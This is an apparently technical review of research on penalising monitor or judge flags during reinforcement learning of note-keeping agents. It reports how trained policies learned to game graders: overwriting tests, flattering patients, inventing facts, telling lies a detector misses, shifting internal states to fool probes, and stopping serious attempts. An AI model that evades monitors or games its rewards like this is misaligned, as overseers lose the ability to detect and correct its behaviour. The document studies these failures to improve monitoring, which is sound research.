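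One system answered yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. A model wrote a search query, a search program fetched a passage, and a second model, the Reader, was supposed to answer from that passage. To check whether it did, Cao and colleagues swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The answer is yes, but a Reader that relies on the passage should switch to no if the passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada.

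At first the Reader followed the swapped passage 86% of the time. During training, its accuracy on the normal task rose, but it followed swapped passages only 54% of the time, close to the 50.6% that a Reader would get by ignoring the passages. (A later summary gives an average of 59% over three runs.) The search program sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so it was often safer for the Reader to answer from what it already knew. The system would fail when someone updated the documents, which is when retrieval matters most.

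In the other system, a Decomposer with 7 billion parameters read the documents and split a hard question into simpler ones. A much weaker Solver, with half a billion parameters, then answered them. During training, the Decomposer began putting the answers in its questions. The share of its questions that contained the final answer rose from 14% to 60%, mostly in a sudden jump after the fourth pass through the data, and the system's accuracy rose by 31 points to 55%.

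Cao and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the effect of the Decomposer's role instructions close to what it had been before training. The share of questions containing the answer stayed at about 14%, and accuracy rose by only 5.7 points. On average across the runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared. They conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

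That is probably right, but 86% is an inexact measure because the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. Accuracy partly recovered, to 35%, at the strongest setting they tried. With the penalty, successive updates to the Decomposer pointed in almost unrelated directions. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that little was left to learn without the shortcut, but a general obstacle to learning could produce much the same pattern.

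Removing all the documents would not have revealed the shortcut. Accuracy fell to 5% without the penalty and 8% with it, because the Decomposer needed the documents whether it used them to split the question or to answer it.

A note-keeping agent could end up like the Reader. It would write faithful notes, the judge would flag nothing, and the agent would answer from a wrong lifespan that it had learned before or stored elsewhere. To check, a developer could change "four to six months" in the note to "ten to twelve months" and rerun the agent. If the answer stays the same, the agent may not be using its notes, or it may have reopened the article and found the right figure, which is the behaviour that repair should produce. The developer can distinguish the two cases by changing the article as well, because an agent that works from either one will then give the new figure.

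### Collapse

Collapse is usually the easiest outcome to detect, as long as something other than the judge measures success. In the four-strategy example, success fell to 30% when the agent avoided keeping notes altogether. For any question that needs notes, this avoidance amounts to collapse.

An average success rate can hide this. The 30% that remains could come entirely from questions the agent can answer from general knowledge, so developers should measure success separately on questions it can't answer without its notes. If another language model scores success, even a complete collapse may go unnoticed. The policy described earlier, for example, refused requests and still earned high marks from two judges.

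Collapse can also be hard to reverse with GRPO. If every rollout in a group fails and the judge flags none of them, the policy learns nothing from that group, so training cannot restore the notes unless some rollout happens to succeed.

### Borderline cases

An agent that keeps fewer but accurate notes could be an example of either repair or avoidance. Suppose the developer lists 50 facts that the task and its likely follow-up questions need, and checks the notes against them. These numbers are invented:

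| | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Clear repair | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Fewer notes, little lost | 38 | 1 | 11 |
| Fewer notes, much lost | 20 | 1 | 29 |

A judge that looks for false notes finds one error in each of the last three rows. In the third row, the agent has replaced seven wrong facts with gaps and kept every correct one. This is an improvement, because a gap can prompt the agent to reopen the article, which a wrong figure usually won't do. It reasonably counts as repair if the agent looks up the missing facts when it needs them. In the last row, the agent has also lost 18 facts that it used to record correctly, which is avoidance.

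It also matters why there are fewer notes. Repeated rewriting is a cause of drift, so an agent that writes a figure down once and leaves it alone has removed part of the cause. Copying whole sentences from the article has a similar effect, but the copies take up space the agent could have used for other facts.

Vague notes are harder to classify. If "four to six years" becomes "short-lived", the new note is true and may be precise enough for comparing ageing in different animals. But if the agent still calculates with years, the vaguer note hides the drift. Asking the agent for the lifespan at that point, with only its notes available, would help to distinguish the two cases. The agent is still working from the drifted information if it gives a figure in years, but not if it asks to see the article again.

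Finally, an agent might leave the wrong figure in its notes but check the article before every answer. The drift remains, but the checking is enough for a job that ends with the answer. Checking would not help in a later session that has the notes but not the article.

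## Does penalising flags teach evasion? The argument premise by premise

A developer who is about to add a drift penalty would like to know in advance whether a falling flag rate will mean repair or evasion. The argument that it will mean evasion has five premises:

1. The judge misses some drifting rollouts, and its misses follow a pattern.
2. The policy sometimes produces that pattern.
3. Rollouts with the pattern earn more than repaired ones.
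4. Training reinforces the pattern before repair takes hold.
5. Nothing else in training removes it.

If all five premises hold, the policy learns to evade the judge. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) expect roughly this. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, they warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting misbehaviour, because training reinforces whatever the monitor misses. But the conclusion depends on all five premises, and each of them can fail.

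### The judge's misses follow a pattern

The best evidence on the first two premises comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which studies judges that accept or reject an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy earns its reward when the judge accepts an answer, so the error that matters is accepting a wrong one. Here, "false-positive rate" means the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. For a drift judge, the equivalent error is passing a drifted note.

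Seven judges graded 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. One judge, a small mathematics model, accepted an unsupported claim of correctness on 90% of the problems, a claim of authority on 61% and text posing as a system message on 30%. On ordinary answers from the policy, the same judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 96.7%. Its high average accuracy therefore did not reveal its high error rates on a few kinds of answer.

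Not every judge has such obvious weaknesses. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six training runs. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a judge with 35 billion parameters accepted a bare symbol as the answer on 84.7% of problems. The audit covers only known weaknesses, so a judge that passes may still have others.

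Unlike these judges, a drift judge can check each note against a long source, but that comparison is much harder than matching two whole numbers. The drift labels discussed earlier contained systematic errors, such as wrongly formatted answers labelled as drift, so this premise seems likely to hold for most drift judges.

### The policy sometimes writes that way

A flaw in the judge has no effect on training if the policy never runs into it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point in general terms: exploration determines which behaviours the reward function ever evaluates. Lyu and colleagues turned it into a number that a developer can calculate before training, which they call exposure:

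$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses in a training step (256 in their runs), p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. An exposure of 3 means that, on average, three worthless answers that show the pattern earn a reward in each step.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses naturally fitted any of the 14 kinds of pattern, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with examples of each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They made three starting policies and rotated the amounts so that every pattern appeared once at each level, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

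They then measured how often each starting policy produced each pattern, recorded the exposures, and trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate program, which gave no reward, checked which answers were really correct. The 36 main runs comprised:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems
- 9 runs with three further judges on hard problems
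- 3 control runs with nothing planted.

A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs that used it, were wrong and got past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns and in none of the controls. In all 12 runs, the first pattern that the policy exploited had the highest exposure, which is frequency multiplied by false-positive rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs it had neither.

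The planted answers made up a large share of the fine-tuning data, about a quarter, so Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its factors pointed to different patterns. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
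| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| | | | | |
| Bare symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Opening words with no work after them | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| | | | | |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, as Lyu and colleagues had predicted before training.

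Planting patterns limits what the study can show about this premise. It shows which pattern comes to dominate when several are available, but the policy's natural patterns were far too rare to spread. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited first. The study also covers only one small model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

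Larger models do find such patterns without help. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. It tried two rewards that scored each investigation in isolation, and the policy gamed both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. Nobody had planted these habits, or those of the policies described earlier that learned to refuse requests and praise their own refusals.

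### Evasion earns more than repair

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still earn more on average after the penalties, reward optimisation can favour treating the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developer wants. This result is conditional, and the four-strategy example showed that whether evasion earns more than repair depends on the penalty weight, the judge's error rates and how repair affects task success.

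Lyu and colleagues' comparison of hard and easy problems shows how much it matters whether the policy has an alternative to exploiting the judge. The original model solved 16.6% of its attempts at the hard problems and 76.1% at the easy ones. The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which happened in 7 of 12 pairs of runs that were identical except for the problems. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation.

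GRPO's normalisation explains much of this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, so an accepted response received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because it was often the only success in its group. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

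A pattern can also be common but bring too little reward for training to reinforce it. In one later run, Lyu and colleagues predicted that text posing as a system message would come to dominate because it had the highest remaining exposure, but its frequency stayed flat. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the starting policy's average output, so producing it brought almost no advantage.

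In these runs, a worthless answer earned as much reward as a correct one, so they overstate how well the premise applies to a drift penalty. Under the combined reward, an evasive note only avoids the penalty, while accurate notes may also raise task success, as they seem to have done in the *TRUSTMEM* experiments.

### Training reinforces evasion before repair takes hold

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the step t at which the first pattern took off followed roughly

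$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

where x is the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 2 takes off at about step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 67. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that a pattern needs a more or less fixed number of rewards to take off, and the patterns in these runs had collected between 234 and 804.

We can calculate exposure for penalties by replacing the false-positive rate with the amount by which a pattern lowers the flag rate. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues rewarded acceptance and didn't penalise flags. Suppose 2% of rollouts contain drift in a form that the judge flags 10% of the time instead of the usual 80%. With 256 rollouts per step, that form avoids 256 × 0.02 × 0.7, or about 3.6, flags per step. A form that the judge never flags but that appears in only 0.5% of rollouts avoids about 1.0 per step. The first form should spread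 sooner because it is more common, even though the judge sometimes flags it.

Repair also avoids flags. If 5% of rollouts already contain repaired notes, and the judge flags those notes 5% of the time instead of 80%, repair avoids 9.6 flags per step. If only flags mattered, repair would spread before either disguise.

The effect of hard problems should have a parallel on tasks where the judge flags most rollouts. When all eight rollouts in a group succeed and the judge flags seven, the formula above, which calculates the standard deviation with n − 1, gives the unflagged one an advantage of +2.47. When the judge flags only one, each of the seven unflagged rollouts gets +0.35. An early evasive note would therefore receive the largest advantage on tasks where the agent almost always drifts.

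Whether repair or evasion dominates by the end of training depends on how common each was at the start and how much reward each earns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports this. In its equation, borrowed from population genetics, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows in proportion to the behaviour's average advantage. The researchers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared the predictions with 318 runs. Initial frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than initial frequency alone, and they correctly predicted that changing the reward would suppress some misbehaviour.

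A simplified version of that equation can be applied to the four-strategy example with a penalty weight of 0.5. Carrying on earned 0.525, repair 0.625 and evasion 0.665. Suppose that 94% of rollouts start out carrying on as before, 5% repair their notes and 1% evade the judge, and that each update raises the logarithm of a strategy's weight by a tenth of its reward. (This ignores GRPO's normalisation within groups.)

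| Updates | Carrying on | Repair | Evasion | Flag rate | Rollouts with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 33% | 38% |
| 200 | 64% | 25% | 11% | 24% | 30% |
| 400 | 15% | 43% | 42% | 10% | 23% |
| 600 | 1% | 31% | 68% | 7% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 7% | 37% |

Over the first 400 updates, the penalty reduces real drift from 38% to 23%, and repair is more common than evasion. After that, evasion replaces repair and real drift rises almost to 38% again, while the flag rate settles at 7%. A developer who audited the notes only at update 400 would conclude that the penalty had worked.

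How common a behaviour is at the start of training can matter more than a small difference in reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which initially common behaviours become more common. This favours repair if the policy already reopens its sources fairly often, and evasion if its usual way of writing happens to avoid the judge's flags.

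### Nothing else in training removes it

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, nothing opposed the exploits, because the judge supplied the only reward and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. Ordinary training has other pressures, most obviously the reward for task success. That reward probably explains why the MEM1 agent went back to searching after its period of avoidance. But it discourages only changes that reduce task success, so it does nothing to stop an agent that hides its drift and still answers correctly.

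Developers may also train the model separately to follow rules and be honest. Baum argues that this may not be enough, because an agent that can tell this training from task training can learn to follow the rules only during the separate training. This is an argument from incentives, and how well models tell the two apart in practice is an open question.

The developer can also patch the judge. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited, because it had been exploiting a different one. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

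In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first even without a patch, and each time the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, it no longer stands out, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. A developer can therefore use exposure to predict where exploitation will start, but a pattern with lower exposure and a higher false-positive rate can still take over.

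Changing the form of the reward can work better than patching it. Rosu and Wang replaced their gamed rewards with one in which the judge compares two investigations of the same model. The new reward resisted gaming better, and the policy matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their combined measure. They also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep the policy from raising false alarms.

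### Evasion without an intention to deceive

None of the five premises requires the policy to intend or understand evasion. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy only had to produce a bare symbol often enough for the reward to reinforce it, whether or not it understood that the symbol would fool its judge.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking a test result and decides against it because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

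An agent could likewise keep accurate notes only because it expects the judge to check them. Its notes would pass every audit of the training runs, but it would have no reason to keep them accurate once it believed nobody was checking.

### When models do aim at the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for its grader's approval and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

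They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's, the preferences are the other way round. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is how often the copy writes in style f. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters, because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it.

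They first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew during the run, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

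Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

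The late checkpoint was far more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Training that teaches a model to cheat has a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to hack its rewards. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

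These results may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This is evidence against the idea that any run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

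Researchers still rely mostly on qualitative arguments to explain why a trait such as reward-seeking becomes more common in some training runs than in others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

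*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it was at the start. This is probably because a trick that fools one judge earns reward only on the tasks that judge scores, whereas working out what the current judge rewards can earn reward on every task. If this is right, a single drift judge on a narrow set of tasks is more likely to teach particular habits of wording, while penalties from many judges across many tasks are more likely to teach the policy to think about judges.

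That would matter for the second premise, because a policy that reasons about its judge might show almost no evasive patterns in samples taken before training but show them often soon afterwards.

### Where the argument fails

The argument fails most clearly when drift lowers task success. In the example with 1,000 updates, if repair raised success to 75% instead of lowering it to 65%, evasion would never overtake repair, however long training lasted. Developers can make repair more likely to raise success by choosing tasks that the agent can't complete from bad notes.

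Repair that is easy to find gives weaker protection. If 30% of rollouts repaired their notes at the start, evasion would need about 850 updates to catch up with repair, compared with 400 if 5% did. That would protect a short run but not a long one, because evasion still earns more.

Evasion also takes longer to catch up with repair if it starts out rare. If only one rollout in 10,000 evaded the judge at the start, evasion would take about 1,550 updates to become as common as repair, and after 1,000 updates repair would account for 90% of rollouts. A developer can check for rarity before training, but the number of samples limits how low a frequency they can confirm. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern missing from 4,000 samples could still have a true frequency as high as 0.075%. At that frequency, evasion would catch up with repair after about 1,050 updates.

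## Experiments that penalised a judge's flags

Exposure and reward give some indication of whether a penalty will teach evasion, but finding out how often it does requires training runs. Wong and colleagues carried out 670 runs, training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on three kinds of task. They ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

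### Three tasks where cheating pays

Each task contains a loophole, and the model learned to use it without any prompt or fine-tuning that suggested doing so.

| Task | What earns reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing all the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwrite the tests so that wrong code passes |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis (sycophancy) |
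| Biographies | Share of facts that are correct, writing quality and, counted double, the number of facts | Invent facts |

Most of the experiments used the coding task. A run counted as hacking if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones. It also counted as hacking if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level, since a policy can avoid flags by giving up on the task. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in hacking.

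Wong and colleagues used two monitors. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which read the problem and the answer. The other was an activation probe, a small classifier that scores the model's internal states from 0 to 1. They trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated datasets, so, like the judge, it had no information about the particular loophole. The monitors performed as follows on a fixed set of coding answers before reinforcement learning began.

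| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheating answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |

### Simple penalties mostly failed

In the simplest design, each flag subtracted 3 points, and a correct solution added 3. In most coding runs, the policy hacked anyway. Policies trained against the judge were slightly better at coding than the original model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse. Both groups were well behind a model trained on the same problems without the loophole.

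The size of the penalty explains part of this. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points if the judge misses it and 0.5 if the judge flags it, which averages about 1.5 when the judge flags 67% of them. An honest attempt averages just over 1.4 after false flags, assuming the 35% success rate that policies had typically reached when cheating broke out. So cheating was about as rewarding as honest work before the policy had learned to evade the judge. With the probe, cheating earned about 2.0 and honest work about 1.3.

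However, comparison with the simulated judges, whose errors were random, shows that patterned errors mattered too. By the same calculation, cheating earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65 with a simulated judge that is 70% accurate, a much bigger advantage for cheating than with the real judge. Yet the simulated judges with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real monitors at both suppressing cheating and preserving coding ability.

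The cheating answers that the real judge missed came with explanations and apparent justifications more often than the ones it caught, even though its prompt warned against taking these at face value.

A policy can evade a probe in two ways. It can write answers that the probe already misses, or its internal states can change so that the same text gets a lower score. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the original model and the trained one and compared the probe's scores. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. Its internal states shifted only after cheating had become dominant, and the average score then fell by 0.24. This order is consistent with the idea of exposure, since a policy can earn reward from the probe's existing weaknesses from the start.

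Internal states shifted mostly in the layer that the probe read and in a nearby one. Probes on more distant layers showed little change or a slight rise.

### Accuracy before training was a poor guide

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with three other judges. One of them, GLM 5.1, was 85.2% accurate on the fixed set of answers, slightly below Qwen3 235B's 85.7%. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to establish a rule.

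Letting the judge reason before it gave a score made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. The earlier finding that policies trained with reasoning judges earned higher scores may therefore depend on which judge is used.

Evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. For three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, the researchers had the other judges assess the same answers.

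| Judge | Role | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Used in the penalty | −43 points | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | −34 points | −50 to −19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | −33 points | −51 to −14 |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | −30 points | −48 to −12 |

With only three runs, the intervals are wide, but all exclude zero. A developer checking for evasion with a held-out judge would have seen some of it and missed much of the rest. The judges came from different developers but shared a prompt, so giving them different prompts might have made them more independent. Wong and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the prompting or that the judges were not strong enough.

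Penalising a model with a better-informed monitor can suppress cheating and still train the model to evade the monitor. The researchers trained a new probe on answers from the first three unmonitored runs, which included examples of this loophole in use. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and used the new probe as a penalty, the model didn't hack in any of them and its internal states didn't shift. With seven new seeds, the penalty also suppressed hacking, but the probe's scores fell by 0.32 as the model's internal states changed.

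In another run, false flags alone taught the policy to lower a probe's scores. The researchers had set the probe's cut-off low, and it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The policy never learned to cheat, so these flags were false. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost no answers, and the outputs looked fine. As a side effect, however, the probe had become much worse at recognising real cheating. On a separate set of known cheating answers, it caught only 48%, down from 89% before training.

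### Weak penalties and strong ones

To measure how heavily a penalty weighs on training, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward,

$$\text{dominance} = \mathrm{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

over the first 20 steps, before cheating emerges. They varied it by changing the cost of a flag (1.5, 3 or 6 points), the monitor's cut-off, and the form of the penalty. A graded penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, so it can cost an answer some reward even when the score is below the cut-off.

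Higher dominance was correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65) and, with probes, more weakly with larger shifts in internal states (−0.24). Penalties with a low weight or a high cut-off didn't reduce hacking. Under those penalties, the policy learned to cheat and incurred an occasional penalty, so it had no need for evasion.

At the other extreme, a graded penalty worth up to 6 points caused 40% of runs to degenerate. The policies in these runs stopped attempting the problems and wrote short, useless programs or, in a few cases, nothing. If a serious but wrong attempt gets a monitor score of 0.3, the penalty is 1.8 points, which lowers its reward from 0.5 to −1.3. A trivial program that compiles and gets a monitor score close to zero keeps almost all of its 0.5. On a hard problem, where most serious attempts fail, the trivial program can be the best answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces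 it. An agent that stops keeping notes because the penalties for false flags are too large would be avoiding the task in the same way.

Such collapses were rare, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs, all on the coding task. Two of the 12 came from a different change to the reward. The risk came mostly from penalties heavy enough to compete with the reward for solving the problem.

### Dropping flagged answers instead

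With screening, a flagged answer earns no reward and is left out of the averages that GRPO uses to compare the other answers, so its text adds nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge. When the monitor was a probe, screening completely prevented the shift in internal states, but some policies still learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed.

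Screening was unreliable even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every answer that met their definition of cheating, 4 of 10 runs still hacked. The definition covered only wrong solutions that passed because the model had overwritten the tests. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and failed attempts to overwrite them, stayed in training, so overwriting could still become the model's usual behaviour. Screening only stopped rewarding cheating answers, whereas a penalty would have trained the model directly against them.

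Memory drift has similar borderline cases. If a judge flags only notes that contradict the article, screening would leave vague or half-supported notes in training. Where those notes appear in successful runs, reinforcing the runs could also make the agent write such notes more often.

### Easier tasks and better designs

Agents are less likely to cheat when honest attempts often succeed. The original model solved an average of 20% of the standard coding problems and 49% of an easier set of the same size. Without monitoring, all the runs on the standard set hacked, and 60% of those on the easier set did. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rate, so easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it. Similarly, the policies that Lyu and colleagues trained exploited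 their judges only on hard problems.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' cut-offs to catch more cheating and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used either a stronger judge or, when the monitors were probes, screening. The table shows how much the rate of cheating fell compared with training without a monitor.

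| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |

In medical chat, the improved judge and the improved probe both reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge didn't reduce medical accuracy, and the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated hacking, but the improved probe hardly helped. The probe caught 68% of invented biographies in its validation set but only about 30% of those the policy wrote as it started hacking.

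The 86.2-point figure needs some care, because a biography counted as hacking only if it had more than about ten facts and less than 20% of them were supported. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many unsupported facts each biography contained. ("Unsupported" means that an excerpt from the person's Wikipedia article didn't back the fact up, so some may be true.)

| Policy | Facts per biography | Share supported | Unsupported facts |
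|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.5 | 23% | 3.5 |
| Trained without the loophole | 5.6 | 49% | 2.8 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 14.4 | 11% | 12.8 |
| Loophole, simple judge penalty | 14.0 | 9% | 12.7 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 6.0 | 32% | 4.1 |

The improved judge cut unsupported facts by about two-thirds compared with no monitor, and the policy didn't achieve this by writing less than the original model did. But it still produced slightly more unsupported facts than before training, and its share of supported facts was well below that of a policy trained without the loophole.

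### An earlier version with better-informed monitors

An earlier version of the coding experiment, from December 2025, had more encouraging results. A penalty based on the correct labels reduced cheating from 79% without a monitor to about 0%. The penalised policies also solved more problems than those trained without the loophole. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the policy cheated in one of three runs, and cheating averaged 15% across the three.

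A probe penalty also worked, with no hacking in three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. The main difference from the later study is that this probe was trained on answers that used the same kind of loophole. The judge also had more information than in the later study, because its prompt listed overwriting the tests as an example of cheating. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still flagged about 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalising its flags gave some protection against hacking but considerably reduced coding ability.

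The earlier runs were also shorter, at 200 steps, and there were only three per condition. With no failures in three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. The two versions suggest that a penalty can work if the monitor recognises the specific fault, and that a generic description of bad behaviour often isn't enough.

### Lie detectors that taught honesty or evasion

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked how accurate a monitor has to be. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions to an AI assistant, each with a true answer and a lie. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either reports a recent incident or denies it.

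Their lie detector was a simple probe on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. They assigned a value of 1 to a true answer, −1 to a detected lie and 2 to an undetected lie, and used these values to simulate which of two answers a reviewer would prefer. The simulated reviewer preferred an undetected lie to a true answer about 73% of the time, and a detected lie to a true answer about 5% of the time. They then trained some policies on these preferences with GRPO, in which the policy generated its own answers and a reward model trained on the preferences scored them. They trained others with DPO (direct preference optimization), in which the policy learned only from the existing pairs of answers. Another language model then checked the trained policies' answers for lies.

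| Training method | Detector's true-positive rate | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Training against the best detector reduced the model's lying rate from about 22%. When the detector's true-positive rate was below about 70%, however, GRPO produced policies that lied more than 85% of the time and almost always evaded detection. With DPO, the lying rate stayed under 25% at realistic detector settings.

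The values show how much of this was due to evasion. If a policy couldn't influence which of its lies the detector caught, then at a true-positive rate of t a lie would be worth

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

on average. This is less than the 1 for a true answer whenever t is above one-third. At 57%, a lie would be worth only 0.29, yet the policy lied almost all the time. It must have learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. DPO gave policies much less opportunity to discover these, since they never saw how their own answers scored.

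A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing this penalty brought the lying rate down towards zero, while weakening it produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, changing the penalty made much less difference. These results matter because recent training recipes for agents often leave the penalty out.

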